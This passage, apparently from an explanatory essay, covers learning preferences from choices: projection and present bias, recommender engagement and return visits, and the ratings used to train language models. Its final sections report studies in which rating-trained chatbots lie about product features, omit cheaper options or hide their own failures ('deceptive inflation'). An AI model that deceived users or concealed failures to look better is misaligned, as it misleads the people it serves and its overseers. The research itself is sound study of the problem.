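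Loewenstein and his co-authors describe an experiment with coffee mugs that gives an idea of the size of α. People who had received a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. The owners guessed $3.93 and the non-owners guessed $4.39. Putting these figures into the formula gives an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the non-owners. These were guesses about other people, who may be harder to predict than oneself. But in a related study, people who imagined owning a mug also predicted a lower selling price than they set once they had it.

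### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts) for delivery a week later. Half chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and half just after lunch. Within each half, some expected delivery in the late afternoon and others just after lunch. When the researchers came back, they told everyone to take whichever snack they wanted, regardless of their earlier choice.

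| Hungry when choosing ahead | Hungry at delivery | Chose unhealthy snack ahead | Took unhealthy snack on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 92% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 88% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 82% |
| No | No | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the numbers of people who changed their minds.)

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected what they ordered. Loewenstein and his co-authors treat the advance choices in the top and bottom rows, where hunger was the same at both times, as people's true preferences. The two middle rows fall between them, as projection bias predicts. Under the softmax, the log odds of an unhealthy choice measure how much more utility the unhealthy snack has. This gives an α of about 0.31 for hungry people ordering for a full stomach and 0.44 for full people ordering for an empty one. With 50 people in each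 group, that gap could easily be due to chance, and Read and van Leeuwen found no significant difference between the two effects.

The last column is harder to explain. People in the top and bottom rows were equally hungry both times, so projection bias predicts no change in their choices. But unhealthy choices rose from 78 to 92 percent in the top row and from 26 to 70 percent in the bottom row. Across all four groups, about seven in ten of those who had ordered fruit switched to something unhealthy, and only about one in twenty switched the other way.

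Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to *present bias*, extra weight on whatever comes immediately. In the standard model, a person multiplies all later utility by a factor k below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. (Economists usually call this factor β, but the softmax also uses that letter.) In their example, a healthy option yields a utility of 25 at first and 200 later, an unhealthy one yields 100 each time, and k is 0.5.

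| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Value when choosing on the spot | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| Value when choosing ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

A person like this orders fruit and later takes chocolate without making a forecasting error. The employees who were hungry when they ordered for a hungry afternoon already wanted chocolate, so they could tell how much they would want it then. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

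### Orders placed in cold weather

When shoppers decide whether to return an item, they make a second choice about it. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, used return decisions to look for projection bias in catalogue sales of cold-weather items. They estimate that when the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent.

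Loewenstein and his co-authors' model of durable goods shows how this could happen. Imagine a jacket that costs $110 and lasts for 100 days. It is worth $1 on an average day, or $100 in total, so it isn't worth buying. On a very cold day it would be worth $1.50. A shopper with α = 0.5 who is deciding on a very cold day values each future day at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.50 = $1.25, or $125 in total, so she orders the jacket. If it arrives on an average day, she values it at $100 and returns it.

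Returns are better evidence than sales here. Someone who orders on a cold day because she correctly expects a cold winter has no special reason to send the jacket back. Returns aren't conclusive, though, because cold days may also attract more casual customers, who return more of what they buy.

Sales data alone can be explained in more ways. Bonan and colleagues (2024) found that customers of an Italian online retailer bought more air conditioners and fewer dryers on hotter days. A working paper, *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, adds that people shopping for air conditioners searched less thoroughly on hot days and chose less efficient models. It notes that memory and attention could explain this behaviour. A hot day may simply remind people of something they had been meaning to buy, without their misjudging how useful it will be.

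If projection bias is responsible, the errors lead to too many purchases overall. A shopper with only one chance to buy a jacket is as likely to skip a useful one because the day is warm as to buy an unneeded one because it is cold. But most shoppers have many chances, and buying is usually easier than returning, so a single cold day can be enough to make them buy. A learner that fits utilities to sales records without accounting for this will tend to overestimate what durable goods are worth to their owners.

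### Bets on one's own choices

A reversal doesn't show whether someone failed to foresee her later tastes or foresaw them and disapproved. Ulysses correctly predicted that he would want to follow the Sirens, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast. Kőszegi and Rabin propose distinguishing the two cases by letting people bet on what they will choose.

A woman who will later choose between a starter and a main course first puts a small bonus, say ten cents, on one of them. She gets the bonus only if she then orders that dish. She will put it on the dish she expects to order if the bonus is too small to affect her order and she prefers having it on the dish she orders rather than on the other one.

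Now suppose she bets on the main course whenever she is hungry and on the starter whenever she is full, but orders according to how hungry she is at the meal. She loses ten cents every time her hunger has changed since the bet. Self-control is an unlikely explanation, because a wish to eat lightly next week shouldn't depend on whether she has just had lunch.

Other bets do reveal self-control problems. If someone always bets that she will exercise, and would commit herself to it if she could, but always ends up watching television, she overestimates her willpower. The evidence is weaker if she exercises a quarter of the time, because she may be betting to give herself a reason to exercise. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure beliefs in that case.

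They call such errors *revealed mistakes*, though they accept elsewhere that some theory of rational choice will always fit the same behaviour. The woman in the restaurant, for example, might enjoy attaching money to dishes she won't eat. They reply that this is a much stranger assumption than a wrong forecast, and that economists who treat every choice as correct also rely on assumptions that choices can't test.

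They also argue that recognising a mistake can make choices more informative. After a coin has come up heads six times, a woman asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails she asks for the reverse. If she thinks the other side is due after a long run, she is choosing blueberries for the case she considers more likely, so she must like them better. An observer who assumes she has no false beliefs, and that her tastes just change with the tosses, learns nothing about which berries she prefers.

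It is harder to infer people's beliefs from their bets when they already have a stake in the outcome. An investor might bet on a market crash because she would need the money more after a crash, even if she thinks a crash is unlikely. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) proposes having her bet on a related event instead, with one bet that counts only if the market crashes and another that counts only if it doesn't, so that her need for money is fixed within each bet. If her bets imply that she gives the related event a 70 percent chance after a crash and 30 percent otherwise, and she is known to give it a 40 percent chance overall, she must put the chance of a crash at 25 percent, since 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40.

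### Choosing from a description and from memory

Detecting a memory error requires comparing people who remember two episodes with people who read about them. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people who read written pain profiles almost always avoided the long trial, whereas most of the cold-water students, choosing from memory, chose to repeat it.

A written description can still serve as a standard here, even though readers can forecast badly. Read and van Leeuwen cite a study in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. But the long trial contains all of the short one, so readers who underestimate the pain will still see that the long trial has more of it. Their error therefore can't explain why they avoid the long trial.

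But the two groups differed in more than their use of memory. When people judged written profiles one at a time, with nothing to remember, most of them followed the peak-end rule and so implicitly favoured some longer profiles over shorter ones that involved less pain. Most of the cold-water students could also say correctly which trial had been longer. The error seems to come more from judging each episode separately than from forgetting the extra 30 seconds. When people judge the episodes separately, they have no occasion to notice that one contains the other.

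Practice didn't remove the error in a similar experiment with noise. People heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to choose the longer version when asked which to hear again. The pattern stayed the same over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

### Separating beliefs from tastes

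Bets and paired descriptions need an experimenter, so economists who have only records of behaviour often rely on an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects one factor in a choice but not another.

Consider a woman who decides each year whether to work. She may like or dislike the work itself, and she may also expect it to raise her household's future income. Using the softmax with β set to 1,

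ln[P(work)/P(home)] = u + q·V.

Here u is how much more she enjoys a year at work than a year at home, q is how much she thinks working raises her chance of a high income next year, and V is the discounted value to her of having a high income rather than a low one. We can't separate u from q using a single year's choices, but V falls as the end of her career approaches. If V falls from 10 to 4 while the left-hand side falls from 1 to −0.2, then the drop of 1.2 equals 6q, so q = 0.2 and u = −1. If income records show that working really raises the chance by 0.3, she underestimates how much working improves her chance of a high income.

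This calculation holds her tastes and beliefs fixed while V changes. If she also comes to dislike work more as she gets older, and u falls by 0.6, the change in V accounts for only half the drop and q is 0.1, but her choices would be the same.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, prove a general version of this result, in which the researcher doesn't know V in advance and works it out from the choices too. Their main assumptions are as follows:

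- People's beliefs about how their situation will change, and their tastes, stay the same from year to year.
- The researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of people's passing whims.
- The researcher knows what people believe in at least one state, for one action.
- One action has a utility of zero in every state.

With J possible states, the method needs 2J consecutive years of choices, or J + 1 if the researcher knows all the beliefs attached to one action. With three income groups, that means six years or four. If people plan without a final year, their choices don't drift in this way, so the researcher needs an additional variable that people forecast correctly and that affects utility linearly.

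An and colleagues applied the method to a long-running American household survey. They found that women with low household incomes were too optimistic about moving up, while women with high incomes were too pessimistic about falling. With correct beliefs, women with low and middle incomes would have been more likely to work, and women with high incomes less likely.

These errors are about income, so the researchers could compare people's beliefs with their later income. Choice records don't show how a job felt, so they don't allow the same comparison for feelings. The method could still help with projection bias if the error concerned something observable. Loewenstein and his co-authors note that their model would hardly change if people understood how hunger affects their tastes but underestimated how hungry they would become. A researcher who could track hunger might then detect the error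 in the same way.

Exclusion restrictions don't always identify exactly how much people discount the future. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider variables that change expected future utility but not current utility, such as a regulation that will raise a household's energy bills in later years. They show that such a variable narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values (leaving aside values close to 1), but several of them may fit. Many researchers had assumed that it would identify a single value.

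Learning how far people foresee their own present bias is harder still. Fang and Wang (2015) offered a proof that choices could reveal this, but *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) disputes the proof. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) recovers k, the ordinary discount factor and people's utilities from how choices change over time, but only by assuming that people know their own k. Without that assumption, the answer depends on what people expect themselves to choose later, which isn't in the data. Kőszegi and Rabin's bets would supply some of this information.

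Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study one-off choices by people who are unsure what they will get and for whom learning more takes effort. With enough variation in the data, a researcher can recover some features of people's payoffs even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown. But if people differ in ways the researcher can't see, the researcher can recover those beliefs only by assuming they aren't too far from the truth.

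### Deciding which choice was the mistake

A reversal or a lost bet shows that two of a person's judgements conflict, but not which to trust. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but asks for one during labour. If she has projection bias, she didn't appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the right one. If she has a self-control problem, her earlier choice is the right one, and she would benefit from being able to commit to it.

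More choices might help to show which explanation is correct. Someone could ask her, while she is in pain, what she would want for a future birth. Projection bias predicts that the pain will make her want an anaesthetic for that birth too. Present bias alone predicts that she will still plan to do without one. But even if the test pointed to present bias, siding with her earlier choice would still be a judgement about which of her preferences should count.

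Kőszegi and Rabin recover utilities despite projection bias by assuming that people judge a state well while they are in it, so a hungry person knows what food is worth to a hungry person. This assumption is normative, and it is plausible for pain. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure and pain directly control consumption and escape, while memories control most other choices, and all the students in the cold-water experiment took their hands out as soon as they could. However, Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that people may judge impulse purchases better before or after the impulse than during it.

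If the on-the-spot choices in the snack experiment were correct, projection bias alone can't explain the advance choices. On that assumption, the employees' true rate of choosing unhealthy snacks was about 90 percent when hungry and between 70 and 82 percent when full. Projection bias would then predict advance rates between 70 and about 90 percent, but three of the four were well below that range, at 56, 42 and 26 percent. The fourth rate, for hungry people ordering for a time when they would be hungry, was 78 percent rather than about 90, so they would have had to underestimate how much hunger made them want unhealthy snacks even though they were hungry when they ordered.

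The advance choices may have been the better ones. An on-the-spot choice could reflect utility over the next few minutes very well and still be a poor guide to total utility, which also includes later effects such as a spoiled dinner. In Read and van Leeuwen's numerical example, the unhealthy option adds up to 200 and the healthy one to 225, so a learner that relied on the on-the-spot choice would recommend the option with the lower total.

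## Can return visits show what people enjoyed?

Recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts and videos people see next, are probably the largest working example of machines learning from choices. People make most of these choices on the spot. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Engineers call such behaviour *engagement*. Since on-the-spot choices can be a poor guide to total utility, some researchers have proposed learning instead from whether people come back.

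### Two selves in one session

A party guest may eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model users of online platforms similarly. Each user has a deliberating self, who decides whether to visit, and an impulsive self, who sometimes carries on to the next item before the deliberating self can object.

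Suppose a woman opens a feed of short videos. While she is interested, each video is worth v to her deliberating self, and watching it costs her w, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video she is still interested with probability c, so she watches 1/(1 − c) worthwhile videos on average. Once she has had enough, she can leave only if the last video didn't appeal to her impulsive self. Each video appeals to it with probability i, which adds i/(1 − i) videos on average. These extra videos are worth nothing to her and still cost her w each. Altogether,

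videos watched = 1/(1 − c) + i/(1 − i)

net utility = (v − w)/(1 − c) − w·i/(1 − i).

Here are two feeds with v = 3, w = 1 and c = 0.5:

| Feed | Impulsive appeal, i | Videos watched | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gossip | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

The gossip feed gets two and a half times as many clicks and is worth a quarter as much to her. If the platform raises i to 0.8, she watches six videos per visit and her net utility falls to zero. Raising i any further makes visiting worse than staying away, so she quits. The platform would see her use climb steadily and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only i, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net utility.

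Longer use can also mean less value even when the user isn't impulsive. In a drawn-out series of tutorials with v = 1.5, c = 0.75 and i = 0, she watches four videos but gets a net utility of only 2.

We can't identify utility from session lengths, even if the model is correct and no matter how much data we have. If we swap the two probabilities in the gossip feed, so that c = 0.75 and i = 0.5, her session lengths have the same distribution, but her net utility is 7 rather than 1.

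Other behaviour could help show what people enjoyed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the feed, because someone who is still interested will carry on after a break, while someone watching only on impulse will tend to leave. They also suggest counting visitors. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content may have become harder to stop watching and less valuable.

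All this depends on the openly stated normative assumption that the deliberating self's preferences are the person's real ones. The model leaves out any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra videos. If the woman enjoys them while watching, her experienced utility is higher than the table suggests.

### Engagement and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement on Twitter differed from users' own preferences. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and answered for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

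Users rated tweets from the engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, and they rated political tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Someone who inferred preferences from time spent would conclude that people preferred this feed, even though they rated its political tweets lower.

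The researchers had also expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test whether rankings bring users back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. Readers did report more happiness (0.12 standard deviations), but also more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09). The ranking seems to have selected for strong feelings of every kind.

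People may want to see more tweets like one they didn't enjoy, such as upsetting news that matters to them. But when Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, the top ten produced more happiness and less anger than the engagement-based feed. They were also less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

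The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The audit also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether people who disliked what they saw stopped coming back.

### Separating utility from impulse by return times

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of people's visits. Their idea is that impulsive content draws people back for a short time, while useful content keeps drawing them back for longer. They write the rate at which a person visits at time t as

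λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁δ₁·exp(−δ₁τ) + a₂δ₂·exp(−δ₂τ)],

where μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and τ is the time since each one. (Statisticians call this a Hawkes process.) The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many further visits a session directly triggers, on average, through impulse and through utility. Impulse fades at the rate δ₁ and utility at the slower rate δ₂.

For example, suppose a gossip session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a science session has the reverse. With δ₁ = 4 and δ₂ = 1 per day, each session raises the visiting rate by the following amounts:

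| Session | Immediately | After one day | After two days | Total visits triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Both sessions trigger the same number of visits, so counting returns wouldn't distinguish them. The timing of the visits does, because the science session has the stronger pull from about eleven hours onwards.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited records of visits would determine the person's two sets of tastes and the two fading rates, and that the standard method of fitting (maximum likelihood) converges on the right values. Their main assumptions are as follows:

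- The platform already knows the features of every item, and a₁ and a₂ depend on them in a simple, linear way.
- The person's sessions vary enough to cover all the features, and the selection on offer stays fixed for at least one stretch of time.
- What the person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before.
- The two fading rates differ.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy in practice, because recommender systems usually adjust to a person's recent activity.

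In tests on a simulated user with 1,000 items to choose from, the method recovered the user's tastes with an error that shrank as the data grew, but it did badly when the two fading rates were equal. Ranking items by estimated utility gave the user the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by impulse and utility together gave little more than half of that once the user's two sets of tastes conflicted even slightly. Some of the tests used about a million sessions, which would take 280 years for someone who opened an app ten times a day, so a platform would have to pool data from people with similar tastes. The model itself generated the data, so the tests can't show whether real people return in this way.

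### What brings people back

Return visits can distinguish a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but treating the slow one as utility is a further assumption that the visits can't confirm. If someone opens an app every morning out of habit, the model may count the habit as utility. It may also count a lasting craving for something the person no longer enjoys. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave long-term addictive use out of their model.

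Even when people think carefully about returning, they decide before the visit, so their choice depends on predicted utility, and they base their predictions largely on what they remember. The colonoscopy trial tracked real returns, but the difference between its two groups was too small to show whether a less unpleasant memory makes people more likely to return.

If people judge online sessions by the peak-end rule, return visits could mislead a learner badly. Suppose a man's enjoyment of four videos is 8, 8, 8 and 2 in one session, and 3, 3, 3 and 8 in another. The first session has the higher total, 26 against 17, but the average of its best and last videos is only 5, against 8 for the second. He would be more eager to return after the second, so a platform trained on returns could learn to save the best video for last instead of making the whole session better. However, people don't seem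 to judge whole days by this rule, and they may not judge sessions by it either.

The most direct evidence on what returns measure comes from *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta. They surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries just after recommending a video to them. Some users rated how likely they were to return for more posts like it, and others rated whether it had been worth their time. The researchers then predicted whether each user would come back to watch videos the next day.

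| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" rating | 78.0% |
| Plus stated likelihood of returning | 83.0% |

People's evaluations of the video they had just seen did not improve predictions of whether they would return, while their expectations about returning improved them a good deal. This fits the view that returns reflect predicted utility more than experienced utility. But a single video may also be too small a part of someone's day to affect whether she returns, however much she enjoyed it. And some people may have answered "very likely" because they knew they opened the app every day. The predictions already used the previous 28 days of activity, which should capture much of this habit, though less of it for people with little recorded activity.

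Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If they had been returning because they correctly expected to enjoy it more than the alternatives, giving it up should have made them less happy.

Failing to return can be just as ambiguous. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as running down with use, so a person may stay away because she has had enough of something she likes. On a job site, she may stay away because she has found a job. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) tested, in an experiment on the job site Wantedly Visit, whether fewer users left under a new ranking. A platform would need to know why users left before counting each departure as a failure.

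### Rankings trained on surveys and returns

Platforms have begun to train their rankings on users' survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system trained on the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta says more users also kept coming back, but gives no figure.

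We should expect a system trained on a survey question to improve the answers to it, so the rise in engagement is more informative. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also improve survey ratings, and here both rose. Still, a video can match someone's interests without making her feel good.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a ranking on people's stated likelihood of returning. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, a site where people save images. The ranking was trained on whether people went back to what they had saved, and clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent.

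Fourteen days may be too short to judge effects on return visits. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. But the direction of an effect rarely changes. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months.

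Most of the exceptions are what Agarwal and colleagues' model would predict. When Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

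Waiting longer can therefore correct for impulses that fade, but it may not correct for memory errors, because people can misremember each new visit in the same way. Practice similarly didn't help in the experiment with unpleasant sounds.

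## What do the ratings used to train language models measure?

Unlike people who return to an app, people who rate a language model's answer often haven't used what they're judging. Companies collect these ratings by asking people to compare two answers or to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Engineers usually fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

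The kind of utility a rating measures depends on the request. Someone who rates a joke has already heard it, so her rating reflects remembered utility from a few seconds ago. Someone who asks which laptop to buy, and rates the advice before buying, can judge how pleasant the conversation was but can only guess how good the laptop will be. Most of what matters to her hasn't happened yet, so her rating mainly reflects predicted utility.

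Hungry shoppers also forecast badly, but the food on the shelf doesn't make them hungry. A language model's answer can change the forecast that the person then reports. Write the rating of answer x as

p(x) = e(x) + f(x),

where f(x) is the forecasting error. Training pushes p up, and it can do so by making answers more useful or by making people too optimistic about them. As with choices, unlimited ratings would not separate e from the error.

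### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters what happened next before asking for a rating. Suppose a shopper has just talked to a shop's chatbot. Write s for the facts about the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and z for her state of mind. EU(s, z) is the discounted sum of rewards she can expect from then on. Her state of mind determines what she buys, and the facts determine how the purchase turns out. Then

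foresight value = Σ b(s | z)·EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s)·EU(s, z),

where both sums run over the possible facts. The probability b(s | z) is what she believes after the conversation, while P(s) comes from a separate model of the world. Her beliefs affect what she buys in both cases, but only in the foresight value do they also affect how good the purchase looks.

In one test, a customer needed an 8K television, but none of the three on sale had that resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings generated the false claim that two of them did, while a model trained with hindsight correctly answered that none did. We can score a suitable television at the lowest price as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and buying nothing as 0. If the customer is 90 percent sure that the false claim is true, her expected score from buying one is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

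| Chatbot's claim | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.8 | −1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight rewards the lie, and training on hindsight rewards the truth.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays the customer and chooses an item, a simulation supplies the result, and the rater sees that result before judging the conversation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but what the chatbot says about an item can't improve the simulated result of choosing it, as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation.

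The rater does still see the conversation, so a charming chatbot might get some credit for charm even after a bad purchase.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as raters see further ahead. If a rater sees N steps of what follows, the difference in utility on which she bases her choice is off by at most

γ^(N+1)·R / (1 − γ),

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

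The proof assumes that raters are unbiased when they add up the rewards they have seen. But the cold-water students had full hindsight, and most still chose the more painful trial. Showing raters a longer stretch of the future reduces forecasting errors but can increase memory errors.

### An experiment with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, the raters and the outcomes, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. The chatbot could see eight features of every option, but the customer had to ask about them.

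Training Llama-2-7B with PPO, a common method, raised the average immediate rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself instead of relying on a model ten times its size.

The researchers checked their simulated raters against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The simulated judgment matched the majority's all ten times. That is encouraging, although a rater that agreed with the majority only 80 percent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine.

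They then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted returns as regret.

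| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "True utility" (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, about a third of the standard error of that difference, so they gave no useful sign of which chatbot served people better. Similar people answered the same question about both chatbots, but their immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. A developer who finds that ratings track benefit before training therefore can't assume that they still will afterwards.

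"True utility" here is the score from the television example, which is −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. The researchers assigned the requirements and nobody took a television home, so the experiment contains no experienced utility from owning anything. A real owner might stop caring about resolution within a week, or come to hate the remote control. The median participant finished in under five minutes, and for the "hindsight" rating, participants revised their judgement of a conversation from moments earlier after learning one fact.

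So the experiment gives strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss facts that raters consider important, but hardly any evidence about feelings. The models it used are also far weaker than current ones, and a more capable chatbot could be more honest, or its dishonesty could be harder to catch.

Hindsight training also failed in one case. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. She bought it, and it met her requirement, so a rater who learned only that would have no complaint. The researchers scored the purchase at 770/950, or 0.81. In their simulations, a fuller form of hindsight that gives the rater all the information brought ratings and utility closer together.

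### Raters who see only part of what happened

The dishwasher customer rated the chatbot without knowing about the cheaper machine. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues analyse training when raters lack such information. They assume that a rater sees some observations, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares options by their expected value under those beliefs. If engineers train in the usual way, without accounting for what raters can't see, a system given unlimited comparisons will learn to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

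Suppose a user asks an assistant to do a job that succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, and the user sees the message "done". An openly reported failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −5 because nobody fixes it. Skipping the job is worth 0. If the user sees no message, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance the assistant skipped the job and a 20 percent chance it hid a failure, so she values silence at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

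| Assistant's behaviour | Real average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, reports failures | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, hides failures | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −1 |

Training on her ratings would produce an assistant that hides its failures, unless she believed there was more than an 80 percent chance that silence meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, since the system scores better by making the rater overestimate it. A system can also waste effort on proving that it did well, which they call *overjustification*. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best and the behaviour that is best are different, training on appearances must lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification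 or both. (The proof assumes that what the rater sees follows from what happened without any randomness.)

Correcting for the rater's beliefs might not let a learner recover what she values, even if it knew those beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. In the example, the user sees "done" after a success whether or not the assistant was set to hide failures. If she considers the two cases equally likely, a learner can infer only their average value from her comparisons. They would fit a value of 6 for each, but they would equally fit 2 for a success with open reporting and 10 for a success with hiding switched on. A learner that settled on the second pair would go on hiding failures.

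In other situations the rater's beliefs leave no such gap, so small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. In four small simulated cases run by Lang and colleagues, training that allowed for the rater's limited view led to the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck, while ordinary training did so in none.

### What people compare in a clip

Even a rater who sees everything may not be rating what the learner assumes. When people compare two short clips of a machine's behaviour, the usual model assumes that they go by the summed reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, which here means how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Write V(s) for the most total reward anyone could still get from state s. When actions have predictable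 results,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

and people tend to choose the clip with less of it.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits anything. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Here are some made-up values:

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards in clip | V(end) | Regret |
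|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −40 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

Summed reward favours the first clip, but most people would surely pick the second.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple game in which they steered a delivery van across a grid and every event had a dollar value. Reaching the destination earned $50, for instance, and hitting a sheep cost $50. The researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. The regret model typically gave a probability of 57 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 percent for summed reward and 50 percent for guessing (prediction losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The advantage is real but small, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

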